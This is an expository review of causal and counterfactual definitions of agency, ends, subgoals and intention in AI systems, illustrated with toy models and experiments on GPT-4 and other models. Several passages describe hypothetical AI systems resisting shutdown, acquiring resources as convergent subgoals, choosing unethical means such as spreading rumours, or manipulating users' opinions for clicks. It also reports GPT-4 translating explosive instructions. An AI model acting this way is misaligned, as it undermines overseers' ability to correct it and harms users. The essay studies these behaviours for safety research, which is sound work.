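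The answer changes if the modeller instead leaves out the blueprint. If people measured temperature on a different scale, someone would have built a different thermometer, so the thermometer now counts as a decision that serves the correct reading. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable in context. That is fair if the labels are meant to describe a situation at a chosen level of detail, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what the designer ultimately cares about.

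The same thing happens with a mouse that wants only cheese if the experimenter records its choices and positions but leaves out the cheese. The cheese is still in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, so the mouse still changes its policy when the ice changes. The mouse's position has no effects in the model, so the procedure labels the position an end. A mouse that wanted the square for its own sake would produce the same records.

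Adding the cheese to the model corrects this mistake, but the mouse may in turn want the cheese only to fill its stomach. Such a mouse would keep responding to where the cheese is unless the experimenter kept it equally full whether or not it found any. A terminal edge therefore shows that the agent values an outcome either for its own sake or for a consequence left out of the model, and the test cannot distinguish between these.

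The test can misclassify a subgoal as an end even if the model omits only some of the goals that the subgoal serves. Suppose a student works for good marks because they lead to a university place and because they please her parents. If an experimenter models only the university place and tells her that admission will be by lottery, she will keep working to please her parents, and good marks will look like an end.

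*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), says that the algorithm discovers agents given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. The abstract of the 2022 version lacks this qualification. In a comment on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton says he expects an agent to still be present when the model is made coarser, but does not expect the same variables to be labelled as decisions or utilities.

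When a variable is left out, the causal test can put a confident label on the wrong variable. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure may instead give a misleadingly low score to a system that pursues an outcome nobody thought to measure. Their measure can also score a subgoal at least as highly as the end it serves.

The label "subgoal" is usually safer than the label "end". If an ideal agent stops responding to an outcome once the experimenter has cut the outcome's modelled effects, then under those conditions the agent does not value the outcome for its own sake, and no consequence missing from the model gives it a reason to respond. Adding missing consequences to the model can change an outcome's label from end to subgoal, but would not normally do the reverse.

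### Where to draw the utility

The procedure gives sensible labels for the mouse that also likes its square, but the theorem does not guarantee them. The theorem requires a path from one of an agent's decisions to each of its utilities that does not pass through another of its utilities. In this example, the only path to the cheese goes through the mouse's position, which is itself a utility.

A modeller could meet the requirement by drawing the gain of 0.2 as a separate variable. The mouse's position would then have two effects, the cheese and the gain from the square, and the first condition would require cutting both links. With both cut, changing the ice would not change what the mouse does. Position would become a subgoal again and the gain would become an end, although the mouse behaves as before.

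Whether this is a better description depends on what the new variable stands for. If it stands for the warmth of the right-hand square, the experimenter can measure and control it. Heating both squares equally would show whether the mouse wants the square or the warmth. But if the variable stands only for the mouse's liking for the square, cutting the link means changing what the mouse likes, so the result would not show whether it originally wanted the square for its own sake.

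Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and intervene on, and to avoid variables whose values logically rule each other out. This advice supports adding a variable for warmth, but not one that only renames standing on the right.

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues assume that some variables in the model represent agents' utilities. They instead treat a utility as a hypothesised mental state and add it to the model as a separate variable. In their diagram of a mouse, getting the cheese is an ordinary variable with an added utility below it. This makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour. But under the link-cutting test, getting the cheese could no longer qualify as an end in such a diagram, because the mouse would value it only through the added utility.

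### Subgoals that serve almost any end

One reason Kenton and colleagues give for studying agents is that AI systems may pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. The link-cutting test is hardest to apply to these subgoals because they help with such a wide range of ends.

Suppose a trading program can spend its earnings on computing time, market data or advertising, and an experimenter wants to know whether it wants money for its own sake. If the experimenter makes only computing time independent of money, the program still has reason to earn money for data and advertising. The same problem arises if the experimenter cuts only the link to data or only the link to advertising, so the program could keep earning in all three experiments even if it has no interest in money itself. The first condition therefore requires cutting all the links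 at once.

The program would still keep earning if the experimenter had overlooked a use for the money. It might be saving to pay a fine, or to buy something that won't be on sale until next year. The more uses a resource has, the more likely the model is to leave one out. The test is therefore most likely to mistake a subgoal for an end when a resource has many uses, and these are the cases that worry safety researchers.

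The cuts also have to be drastic. A structural mechanism intervention on computing time makes computing time independent of everything in the model that normally affects it, so the program could not get more by asking its owners or by using its existing machines better. The program must also learn that money has become useless. It still has a reason to earn money if it can save its earnings and expects them to regain their value after the experiment. If training has already fixed the program's policy, it may not respond to the cuts.

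In a simulation, an experimenter could rewrite the rules so that money never buys anything, but nobody can do this in a real economy. Roman Leventov, a critic of the method, argues in a comment on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it and it is visible only through the variable it governs. This seems too strong, since people can have good evidence about how prices work without being able to set them. But without the experiment, the label on such an arrow would rest on a prediction of what the agent would do.

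Self-preservation is also hard to test, because staying switched on affects almost everything a program does later. To cut these links, an experimenter would have to ensure that the same things happen whether or not the program is running, for example by having an identical copy take over its work whenever someone switches it off. A program that wants to stay on only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist being switched off. If it knew about the copy and still resisted, the test would classify staying on as an end, although the program might instead want to be the one that finishes the work.

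An experimenter who cannot cut every link can still learn something by cutting the most important ones and measuring how much the agent will give up for the resource before and after. Suppose the trading program will work up to ten hours for a certain sum, but only one hour once that sum can no longer buy computing time, data or advertising. Those three uses account for nine of the ten hours, and unless money has some overlooked drawback, the program values the sum for its own sake at no more than the remaining hour.

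## Which effects of an action did the agent intend?

Money may be only a subgoal for the trading program, but the program still earns it on purpose. Its computers also warm the room, but only as a side effect. Several researchers count an effect as intended if the agent would act differently were that effect going to happen anyway. The program would stop trading if the money were coming anyway, but not if the room were going to be warm anyway.

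### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a definition for agents that maximise expected utility. They compare the chosen action, a, with a reference set of alternatives that the modeller picks. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ (or is the whole of it) that meets two conditions:

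1. At least one alternative would be as good as a, or better, if the variables in O′ took the values that a would give them.
2. No smaller set drawn from O′ meets the first condition.

Writing EU for expected utility, the first condition is that some alternative a′ satisfies

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ as it would be under a).

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) applies this to a plane owner who can either bomb their own plane for the insurance or go shopping. The payout is worth 100 to the owner and shopping is worth 1. The passengers' deaths reduce the value of bombing by L, so planting the bomb is worth 100 − L. L must be less than 99, or the owner would rather shop. The table shows what shopping would be worth if one effect of the bomb were going to happen anyway.

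| Effect that happens anyway | Value of shopping | Does the owner intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 101 | yes |
| The plane explodes | 101 − L | yes |
| The passengers die | 1 − L | no |

When an owner bombs their plane for the insurance money, the explosion counts as intended because it leads to the payout. The passengers' deaths do not count as intended, because the owner would still need the bomb to get the money even if they knew the passengers would die anyway. Ashton doubts that such comparisons always make sense, since an insurer would not normally pay for a plane that had not exploded.

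Courts do not excuse the owner on these grounds. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to follow from the action and the defendant knew this. Ashton also defines this "oblique" intent, which covers any side effect that is likely enough given the action, or given that the agent gets what it wanted. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner collects, so the definition covers them. It uses the agent's utility function only to identify the intended results, and uses probabilities to determine which side effects also count as intended.

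The choice of alternatives also matters. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take either of two jobs. Each pays $1,000, which he values at 5, and requires effort, which he values at −1. One would also impress his girlfriend (3), and the other would please his parents (2). He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total value of 7.

Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Not working would be worth only 5 if he had the money anyway and only 3 if she were impressed anyway, but it would be worth 8 if both were true. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because the other job would be worth 9 if she were impressed anyway. This matches ordinary speech, where the answer to "Why did you take that job?" depends on what else the person might have done. But it also means that an observer has to choose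 a comparison before saying what an agent intends.

### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to bring about a particular outcome. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the outcome must be possible given the action, and no other possible value of the variable may have a higher expected utility.

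The last requirement is so strict that someone who buys a lottery ticket would intend only to win the jackpot, even if they would be delighted with a smaller prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that "hope" may be a better word than "intend" in such cases, and that an agent might hope for any reasonably good outcome.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, drop this requirement. They keep the comparison with an alternative, but they hold an outcome fixed only in some settings. A setting is one way that everything left to chance could turn out. Suppose an agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if that outcome and setting belong to a collection that meets two conditions:

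1. Some alternative policy would do at least as well as π if the outcomes in the collection, in their chosen settings, came out as they do under π.
2. Removing any outcome or setting from the collection would make this false.

Only settings in which the operation would save the patient matter for the surgeon. The second condition excludes settings in which the patient would die with or without surgery, because holding the death fixed there changes nothing. The definition therefore implies that the surgeon intends survival but not death, without needing to mention the best possible outcome.

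Ward and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that knows whether a user likes comedy or drama and chooses what to show them. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which also gives the algorithm its reward, but the algorithm cannot make this happen.

An example with invented numbers shows how the definitions differ. The user is in the mood for comedy 45% of the time, in the mood for drama 45% of the time, and asleep the other 10%. The algorithm gets 1 if the user watches while awake, 2 if the user is asleep and the app plays all night, and 0 if the user leaves. Always showing addictive content has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. Always showing the wrong genre has an expected value of 0.2, all from when the user is asleep.

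The wrong genre would be worth 1.1 only if users were guaranteed to watch in both settings where they are awake. Guaranteeing this for sleeping users adds nothing, because they already stay. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm therefore intentionally causes users to watch when they are awake, but does not intentionally cause sleeping users to stay.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of bringing about an outcome gives the opposite answer. Under this definition, the algorithm intends to affect what the user does, and the best thing the user might do is fall asleep, so falling asleep is the only outcome it intends. Ward and colleagues identify two faults in this result, which are that the algorithm "intends" something it cannot influence and that it does not intend the outcome that explains its choice. They prove that their own definition avoids the first fault, since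 it lets an agent intentionally cause an outcome only if the agent's decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

Their definition still depends on which policies are compared. Matching each user's taste is also worth 1.1, so it is already as good as showing addictive content, without guaranteeing any outcome. Compared with that policy, the algorithm that shows addictive content does not intend people to watch. This is reasonable, because getting people to watch is no reason to choose addictive content over content they like. But a designer who compared only these two policies would find no intention at all.

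### Tests on trained systems

Experimenters can't simply look up a trained system's utility function or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome, and the system counts as having intended that outcome if its policy changes in response. This definition agrees with the one based on utility and beliefs if the system chooses the best policy after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains something by doing so. Without these assumptions, a system could count as intending an outcome if it reacted to the intervention for any reason.

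In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. Ward and colleagues reinterpret other researchers' experiments on agents trained to play it. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept heading for the end of the level. Another agent had trained with the coin in many different places, and it stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin.

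They could not check every combination of outcomes that might explain the first agent's behaviour, so the result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it. Both agents had also finished training, so the second may have been following the same rule throughout, such as "go to the coin if you can see it", and behaved differently only because the screen looked different.

Ward and colleagues also tried their definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help.

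In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and, once the user had said that, towards "banana". This suggests that the definition also covers subgoals, though GPT-4 had been told about this one in its instructions.

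The definition gave a less convincing result in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

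The extra sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. Naming C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would have shown which of these caused the refusal. Each demonstration uses a single conversation, so they show how to apply the definition but not how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition on a larger scale, using sets of multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4. One question asks the model what to do for a user with a headache. The options include suggesting a painkiller, rest in a quiet room, and alcohol. The model then gets the same question with the added statement that the user has already taken a painkiller. It counts as intending to help if it picks a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second time.

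The smallest models had the lowest scores for helpful and harmless intent. GPT-4, the largest models from Mistral and Meta's Llama family, and two of Anthropic's Claude models came close to a perfect score. Ward, Yang and colleagues link the small models' low scores to weak reasoning and adaptation. This suggests the test partly measures whether a model understands the extra statement, since even a model that intended to help would fail if it did not understand the point about the painkiller.

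Another experiment tested whether models would do something unethical to reach a goal. In one question, the goal is to get the user a better job, and the only suitable job belongs to the user's boss. One option is to spread rumours about the boss. In a second version, other jobs are available, so the rumours are unnecessary. A model counts as intending the unethical step if it chooses the rumours only when they serve the goal. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest score, and a Llama chat model with 13 billion parameters had the lowest.

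But that Llama model usually chose the unethical option in both versions, so its low score meant only that its bad choices did not depend on whether they helped. Judging whether a model is safe requires seeing its answers to both versions as well as the score.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a different test that starts from a recording of an agent's actions. An analyst computes one score for intention and another for agency. If the agency score is too low, or the intention score falls between two thresholds, the analyst generates similar scenarios and pools the results. Pooling makes the verdict depend less on any one change, such as the sentence about C-4. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, and treats an outcome as intended if it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. That reason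 may be easier to establish, but it is more the designers' than the system's.

### Reading incentives off a graph

Researchers can sometimes rule out an intention without experiments. To define an instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues imagine that one variable responds to a decision the agent didn't make, while everything else responds to the actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over that variable if, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the agent's expected utility.

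The mouse on the ice gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it goes right. If it still chose right but its position were what it would have been had it gone left, the probability would be 0.30, so the mouse has an instrumental control incentive over its position. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the probability would be 0.5 in both cases and the mouse would have no such incentive.

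Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive can exist only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility. With such a path, the incentive exists for some choice of numbers, but not necessarily for the real ones. Ward and colleagues prove the same result for their definition of intention. The graph also cannot show how strong an incentive is.

A designer can use this result to remove an unwanted incentive. If Everitt and colleagues' recommender system is scored on predicted clicks instead of real ones, there is no path from its posts through the user's changed opinions to its reward. The system still has an incentive to influence the predicted clicks, so it should still show people things they like.

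An invented example shows why Kenton and colleagues objected to a click model trained on past user data. New users click on 50% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones, but users who have seen many angry posts become angrier and click on 80% of angry posts. If the past data come mostly from these angrier users, the model predicts an 80% click rate for angry posts, and the recommender shows angry posts to everyone. If angry posts did not change people's opinions, the model would predict 30% and the recommender would show calm posts.

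Kenton and colleagues say that such a recommender can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because its policy depends on how its posts change them. It arguably gains nothing by changing its current user's opinions, because the click model is already fixed, but it would still show posts that make people angrier, which the redesign was meant to prevent. Ward and colleagues' definition would not capture this effect either if applied to the same graph, because it also requires a path to the reward.

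Everitt and colleagues had warned that the click model must predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered on its own. In the example, this would bring the prediction for angry posts back to 30%.

### Means and ends

These definitions separate intended effects from side effects, but not ends from subgoals. Suppose the mouse that wants only cheese also leaves paw prints in the frost as a side effect. It intends to affect its position because, if its position were fixed to what it would be after going right, going left would give it the same 0.70 chance of cheese. For the same reason, it intends to affect whether it gets the cheese. Only the link-cutting test in the last column distinguishes the subgoal (position) from the end (cheese).

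| Effect | Intended? | Instrumental control incentive? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | yes | yes | yes |
| Landing on the right | yes | yes | no |
| Leaving paw prints | no | no | no |

Ward and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because someone who intends a result should also count as intending the steps needed to reach it. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off. Knowing that the resistance is not an accident is useful to someone worried about it, even if the definition does not show whether the robot values staying on for its own sake.

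However, the definitions can also leave out an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job at 10 each, and studying at −1. Studying gets her good grades, which get her the job, for a total of 19. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make her stop studying, so by their definition she intends to get good grades but not to get the job. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because it also excludes any outcome that does not need to be guaranteed to make the alternative as good.

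Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment the student gets from good grades. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job would then also make her stop studying, while guaranteeing only one would not, so the job counts as intended. This changes the model but not the student's wishes or behaviour.

An experimenter can still learn about an agent's ends by guaranteeing one outcome and watching whether the agent pursues another. If the experimenter guarantees the beans, the coffee robot skips collecting them and goes on to the machine. Guaranteeing the coffee instead has the same effect as cutting the link from beans to coffee, so the robot has no reason to collect beans unless it also wants them for something else.

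## Is the agent the trained policy or the process that trained it?

The experiment can reveal the coffee robot's goal only if the robot can still change its behaviour after the experimenter guarantees the beans. But many AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a program's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers often leave these numbers fixed afterwards, which produces a frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

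### The thermostat and its designers

They start with a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because it doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by their definition. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so this larger system counts as an agent.

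The same reasoning applies to a program that has learned to go right in the mouse's game. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left after training, the program still goes right and usually misses it. If the experimenter had made this change before training, the program would have learned to go left. A model that includes training therefore has an arrow from the cheese to the policy, but a model of the finished program does not.

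Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient.

This has odd results for living things. In the comments on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. One of the authors replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so evolution made the decision behind the reflex, and likewise for the ant. The author distinguished these cases from "proper agents", which don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably doesn't.

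The author described these ideas as half-developed, and the paper does not define a proper agent. The distinction still matters for safety because companies usually release the policy without the training process. A company that knows the training process was an agent knows what that process selected for, but not whether the released policy will adapt when someone tries to stop it.

### What it takes to be aware of a change

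Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if it comes before agents choose their policies, so the agents can adapt to it, and post-policy if it comes after. In a mechanised model, pre-policy interventions change mechanism variables and post-policy interventions change object-level variables.

Kenton and colleagues say that an agent must be "aware" of a change to adapt to it, but they do not mean conscious. The mouse becomes aware of new odds by playing many rounds under them, while a person can be told about them. To make a training process aware of a change, the developer has to run the training in the changed environment.

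For a frozen policy without memory, every later change is post-policy, even a permanent one. The program would learn nothing from a thousand rounds with the cheese on the left. Because its rule never changes in response to anything, the procedure for finding agents labels its choice a chance variable, whether the program had learned to want cheese, had learned to want the right-hand square, or was repeating a fixed movement. The label shows that the program does not adapt, but does not help determine which of these descriptions best fits what it learned.

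### Why a frozen policy might persist

An experimenter could still cut the link between position and cheese after training, by handing out cheese with probability 0.9 wherever the mouse lands, and watch what the policy does. If the mouse keeps heading for the right-hand square, it may value the square for its own sake, it may want only cheese and not know about the handouts, or it may be following a habit.

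A further experiment can help if the policy can see what kind of ice it is on. In an invented version of the game, the mouse usually keeps its footing on blue ice and usually slips to the opposite side on white ice. The mouse knows this, and goes right on blue ice. The table gives the mouse's choice on white ice, assuming the experimenter hands out cheese on both sides.

| Why the mouse goes right on blue ice | Does not know about the handouts | Knows about the handouts |
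|---|---|---|
| Wants the right-hand square | left | left |
| Wants only cheese | left | no reason to prefer either |
| Always goes right from habit | right | right |

Testing with white ice is enough to identify the mouse with the simple habit. To tell the other two apart, the experimenter has to inform the mouse about the handouts, which is difficult with a frozen policy. A green light could announce them, but a policy trained without the light won't have learned to connect it with cheese.

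The developers could instead include the green light and the handouts in training. But every choice would then earn the same reward whenever the light was on, so training would not discourage a cheese-seeking policy from going to the square anyway. A small penalty for going there would discourage it, but might also train a square-seeking policy to stop pursuing the square. Teaching the policy about the handouts could therefore change what the experimenter wanted to measure.

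Habits can also be more complicated than always going right. A policy trained on both kinds of ice might have stored two responses, "right on blue" and "left on white", and would then make the same choices as a mouse that wants the square. To expose these responses, the experimenter would need to test the policy in a situation that training did not cover. If the policy then failed to reach the square, it might lack the goal, or it might have the goal but not understand the new situation. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, face the same ambiguity.

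*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) describes an agent's choices using its subjective causal model, a structural causal model that accounts for the policies the agent chooses in different scenarios. It calls an AI weakly predictable under a given change if at least one of the AI's possible actions is provably worse than another. The mouse's belief about the handouts would be part of its subjective causal model. An observer who does not know about this belief cannot treat the mouse's persistence as a mistake or as evidence that it likes the square.

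### What retraining can and cannot show

Retraining makes the full link-cutting test possible, because the training process can adapt to the cut. Suppose the developers train a new program while handing out cheese with probability 0.9 on both sides. Every policy earns 0.9 on average, so changing the ice does not change which policy training produces, provided training breaks ties the same way. The right-hand square is therefore a subgoal of the training process, which rewarded landing there only because the cheese was usually there.

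Retraining from scratch cannot show whether the earlier policy valued the square for its own sake, because that policy plays no part in the experiment. The original reward could not have favoured one goal over the other either, since a policy seeking the square and a policy seeking cheese would both have gone right in the original environment and earned 0.70. This argument follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment, and Kenton and colleagues do not make it.

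For example, people plausibly like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive. If evolution started again in a world where sugar had no nutritional value, it would probably produce creatures with no taste for it. This would explain why people came to like sweetness, but it wouldn't show that people today eat cake only for its calories, since many would still eat it if it had none.

The developers could also start from the old policy's parameters and continue training under the cut. This brings the old policy into the experiment, but the result is still hard to interpret. If the policy stops heading for the square, the extra training may have removed a preference for it. If the policy still heads there, training may have given it no incentive to change, since every choice earns 0.9.

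Retraining is thus a good way to find out what a training process rewards. We can find out what a particular trained policy values only if that policy can respond to new information while its parameters stay the same.

### Adapting through memory and instructions

A frozen policy can adapt to a changed environment if it has a memory. For example, a program could record the last twenty rounds and choose the side that has yielded more cheese when chosen. If the experimenter moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left, the program will soon switch sides, although its parameters have not changed. Kenton and colleagues say only that a learned policy "in general" won't be an agent, which leaves room for such cases.

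Whether this program counts as an agent depends on what the modeller calls its policy. The program's probability of going right in a given round adapts to the new odds, so the experimenter can detect an agent if the modeller calls that probability the policy. It is equally accurate to call the policy the whole rule that turns twenty records into a choice, but the experimenter cannot then detect an agent, because that rule never changes.

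An online commenter on the method raises this problem with three example programs. The first always goes left because the cheese was on the left throughout its training. The second can see the cheese and goes to it even when it appears on the right. The third is a language model with fixed parameters that acts in a simulated world and adjusts its movements when gravity weakens. The commenter would call the second and third programs agents, and suggests treating the language model's learning within a session as the mechanism that sets its policy.

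The third example fits the definition well if the modeller follows that suggestion. It is less clear whether the second does. Like the mouse that sees the cheese before it moves, the program in the second example follows the same rule wherever the cheese is, so to test it the experimenter would have to change what reaching the cheese achieves. A program that kept walking to the cheese after that change would fail the test, even if its earlier behaviour looked sensible.

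The reader who asked about reflexes also asked how to separate policies from other variables, and the author pointed to the repeated game in the paper's appendix. Merging the rounds gives a natural way to separate them, since the policy is whatever stays fixed within a round but can change between rounds. This works for the program with twenty records but is less helpful for an assistant that handles one long task and learns something important halfway through. Leventov objects that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others who know this will plan for it. He considers it dangerous to assume that policies stay fixed within a round when reasoning about agents that can reflect and plan.

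In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They place language models among those that learn from others because people can teach them some things in a prompt. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts by intervening on mechanisms over different timescales, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the intervention.

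This makes the choice between policy and training process less stark. A trained model may adapt to a new instruction within seconds but to a change in its reward only through retraining. An experimenter can test the model itself with changes it can adapt to without retraining, for instance by telling the trading program that money will no longer buy anything. If the program keeps earning money, the experimenter still has to check whether it understood and believed the message. If it stops, it may have taken the message as an instruction to stop, just as GPT-4 may have reacted to the word "C-4" rather than to the claim that the user already knew how to make it.

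### What an adaptive policy must have learned

If a policy adapts well to many different changes in its environment, ignorance and simple habit become less likely explanations of its behavior. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) formalizes this idea by proving that an agent's policies under a large enough set of changes determine a causal model of its environment.

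An invented example shows how this can work. A mouse on a dry floor picks a square and eats if the cheese is there. An observer knows what the mouse wants but not q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. In a random fraction m of rounds, the observer moves the cheese to the left, and in the rest leaves it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q. A mouse that knows m and chooses well will switch from right to left when this falls to one half, so the observer can calculate

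q = 1 / (2(1 − m)).

If the mouse switches at m = 4/9, then q is 0.9. We can therefore learn a fact about the mouse's environment just by observing how its choice changes.

The theorem covers local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, and random mixtures of them. It makes these assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent has the best policy for every such mixture.
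- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
- The decision does not affect any of the variables through which the environment influences the utility.

For almost all parameter values of the model, the policies then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

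Richens and Everitt extend the result to imperfect agents using regret, which is how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. If the mouse accepts any policy within 0.1 of the best, it could switch anywhere between m = 0.39 and m = 0.5, so the observer would estimate q at between 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough for finding good policies after a change.

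The theorem does not require all the policies to come from one trained program. If developers retrain a program after each change to the environment, we can still infer how the environment works from the resulting policies, but each program could have learned its part from fresh experience. There is a stronger case that a frozen policy contains a causal model if that same policy adapts when its inputs indicate which change has occurred.

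The last assumption in the list is a more serious limitation for identifying subgoals. On the ice, the mouse's decision affects its position, which affects whether it eats, so the theorem does not apply. A subgoal is an outcome that an agent brings about as a step towards something else, so it always lies between a decision and a utility in this way. The theorem therefore excludes all tasks in which an agent pursues subgoals.

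In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result that covers such tasks. Their agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching a certain state or completing a series of steps. It sees the full state and does not choose at random. The environment has at least two actions and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. Its transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action, never change.

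Let n > 1 be the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. For all such goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.20 at n = 11 to about 0.065 at n = 101. Agents that can complete longer tasks must therefore have learned more about their environment.

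In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible ways of succeeding. For example, an observer could let the mouse succeed either by landing on the right more than 70 times in 100 attempts or by landing there at most 70 times. The mouse's choice shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve, and varying the number narrows down the slip probability. In experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even when the agents badly violated the proof's assumption about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when the agent sees only part of its environment and chance plays a larger role.

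The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy cannot be used to derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities. A system can therefore be good at reaching the next state without learning a model recoverable from its behaviour.

A policy that handles long tasks is therefore unlikely to be a simple habit, but it may still act as if a link exists after an experimenter has cut it. The theorem assumes that the environment never changes, so the model it recovers describes the environment in which the agent became competent. A mouse with a perfect model of the old rules would keep heading for the right-hand square until it learned about the handouts.

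The theorem also does not show what the agent wants. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model of the world, whereas they infer the model from the policy and its goals. Extracting a policy's world model and then using it to work out what the policy values may not work, because the extraction assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives. If the agent has come to value something else, the extracted model may be wrong.

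## How can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

Under the causal test, a variable either is an agent's decision or is not, and a frozen policy generally fails, however reliably it finds the cheese. Another approach measures the degree of goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts what a system already does. A frozen policy can score high on this measure.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device reacts to its inputs by a rule, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent chooses the actions that best serve a goal, such as reaching a balloon. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the position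 on the board. It is still easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words, while describing its reactions takes a huge list of numbers. For a thermostat, the device description "heat the room when it is cold" and the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The observer starts by treating the two descriptions as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule to the system's actions:

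P(agent | actions) = A / (A + B).

A is the probability of those actions if the system is an agent, averaged over many possible goals and levels of competence. B is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over many possible rules. The most general version gives less weight to goals and rules that take a longer computer program to describe. Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with this version. A device's program can contain a planner that works out how to reach goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner to the description. Penalising long-running programs would reduce the problem.

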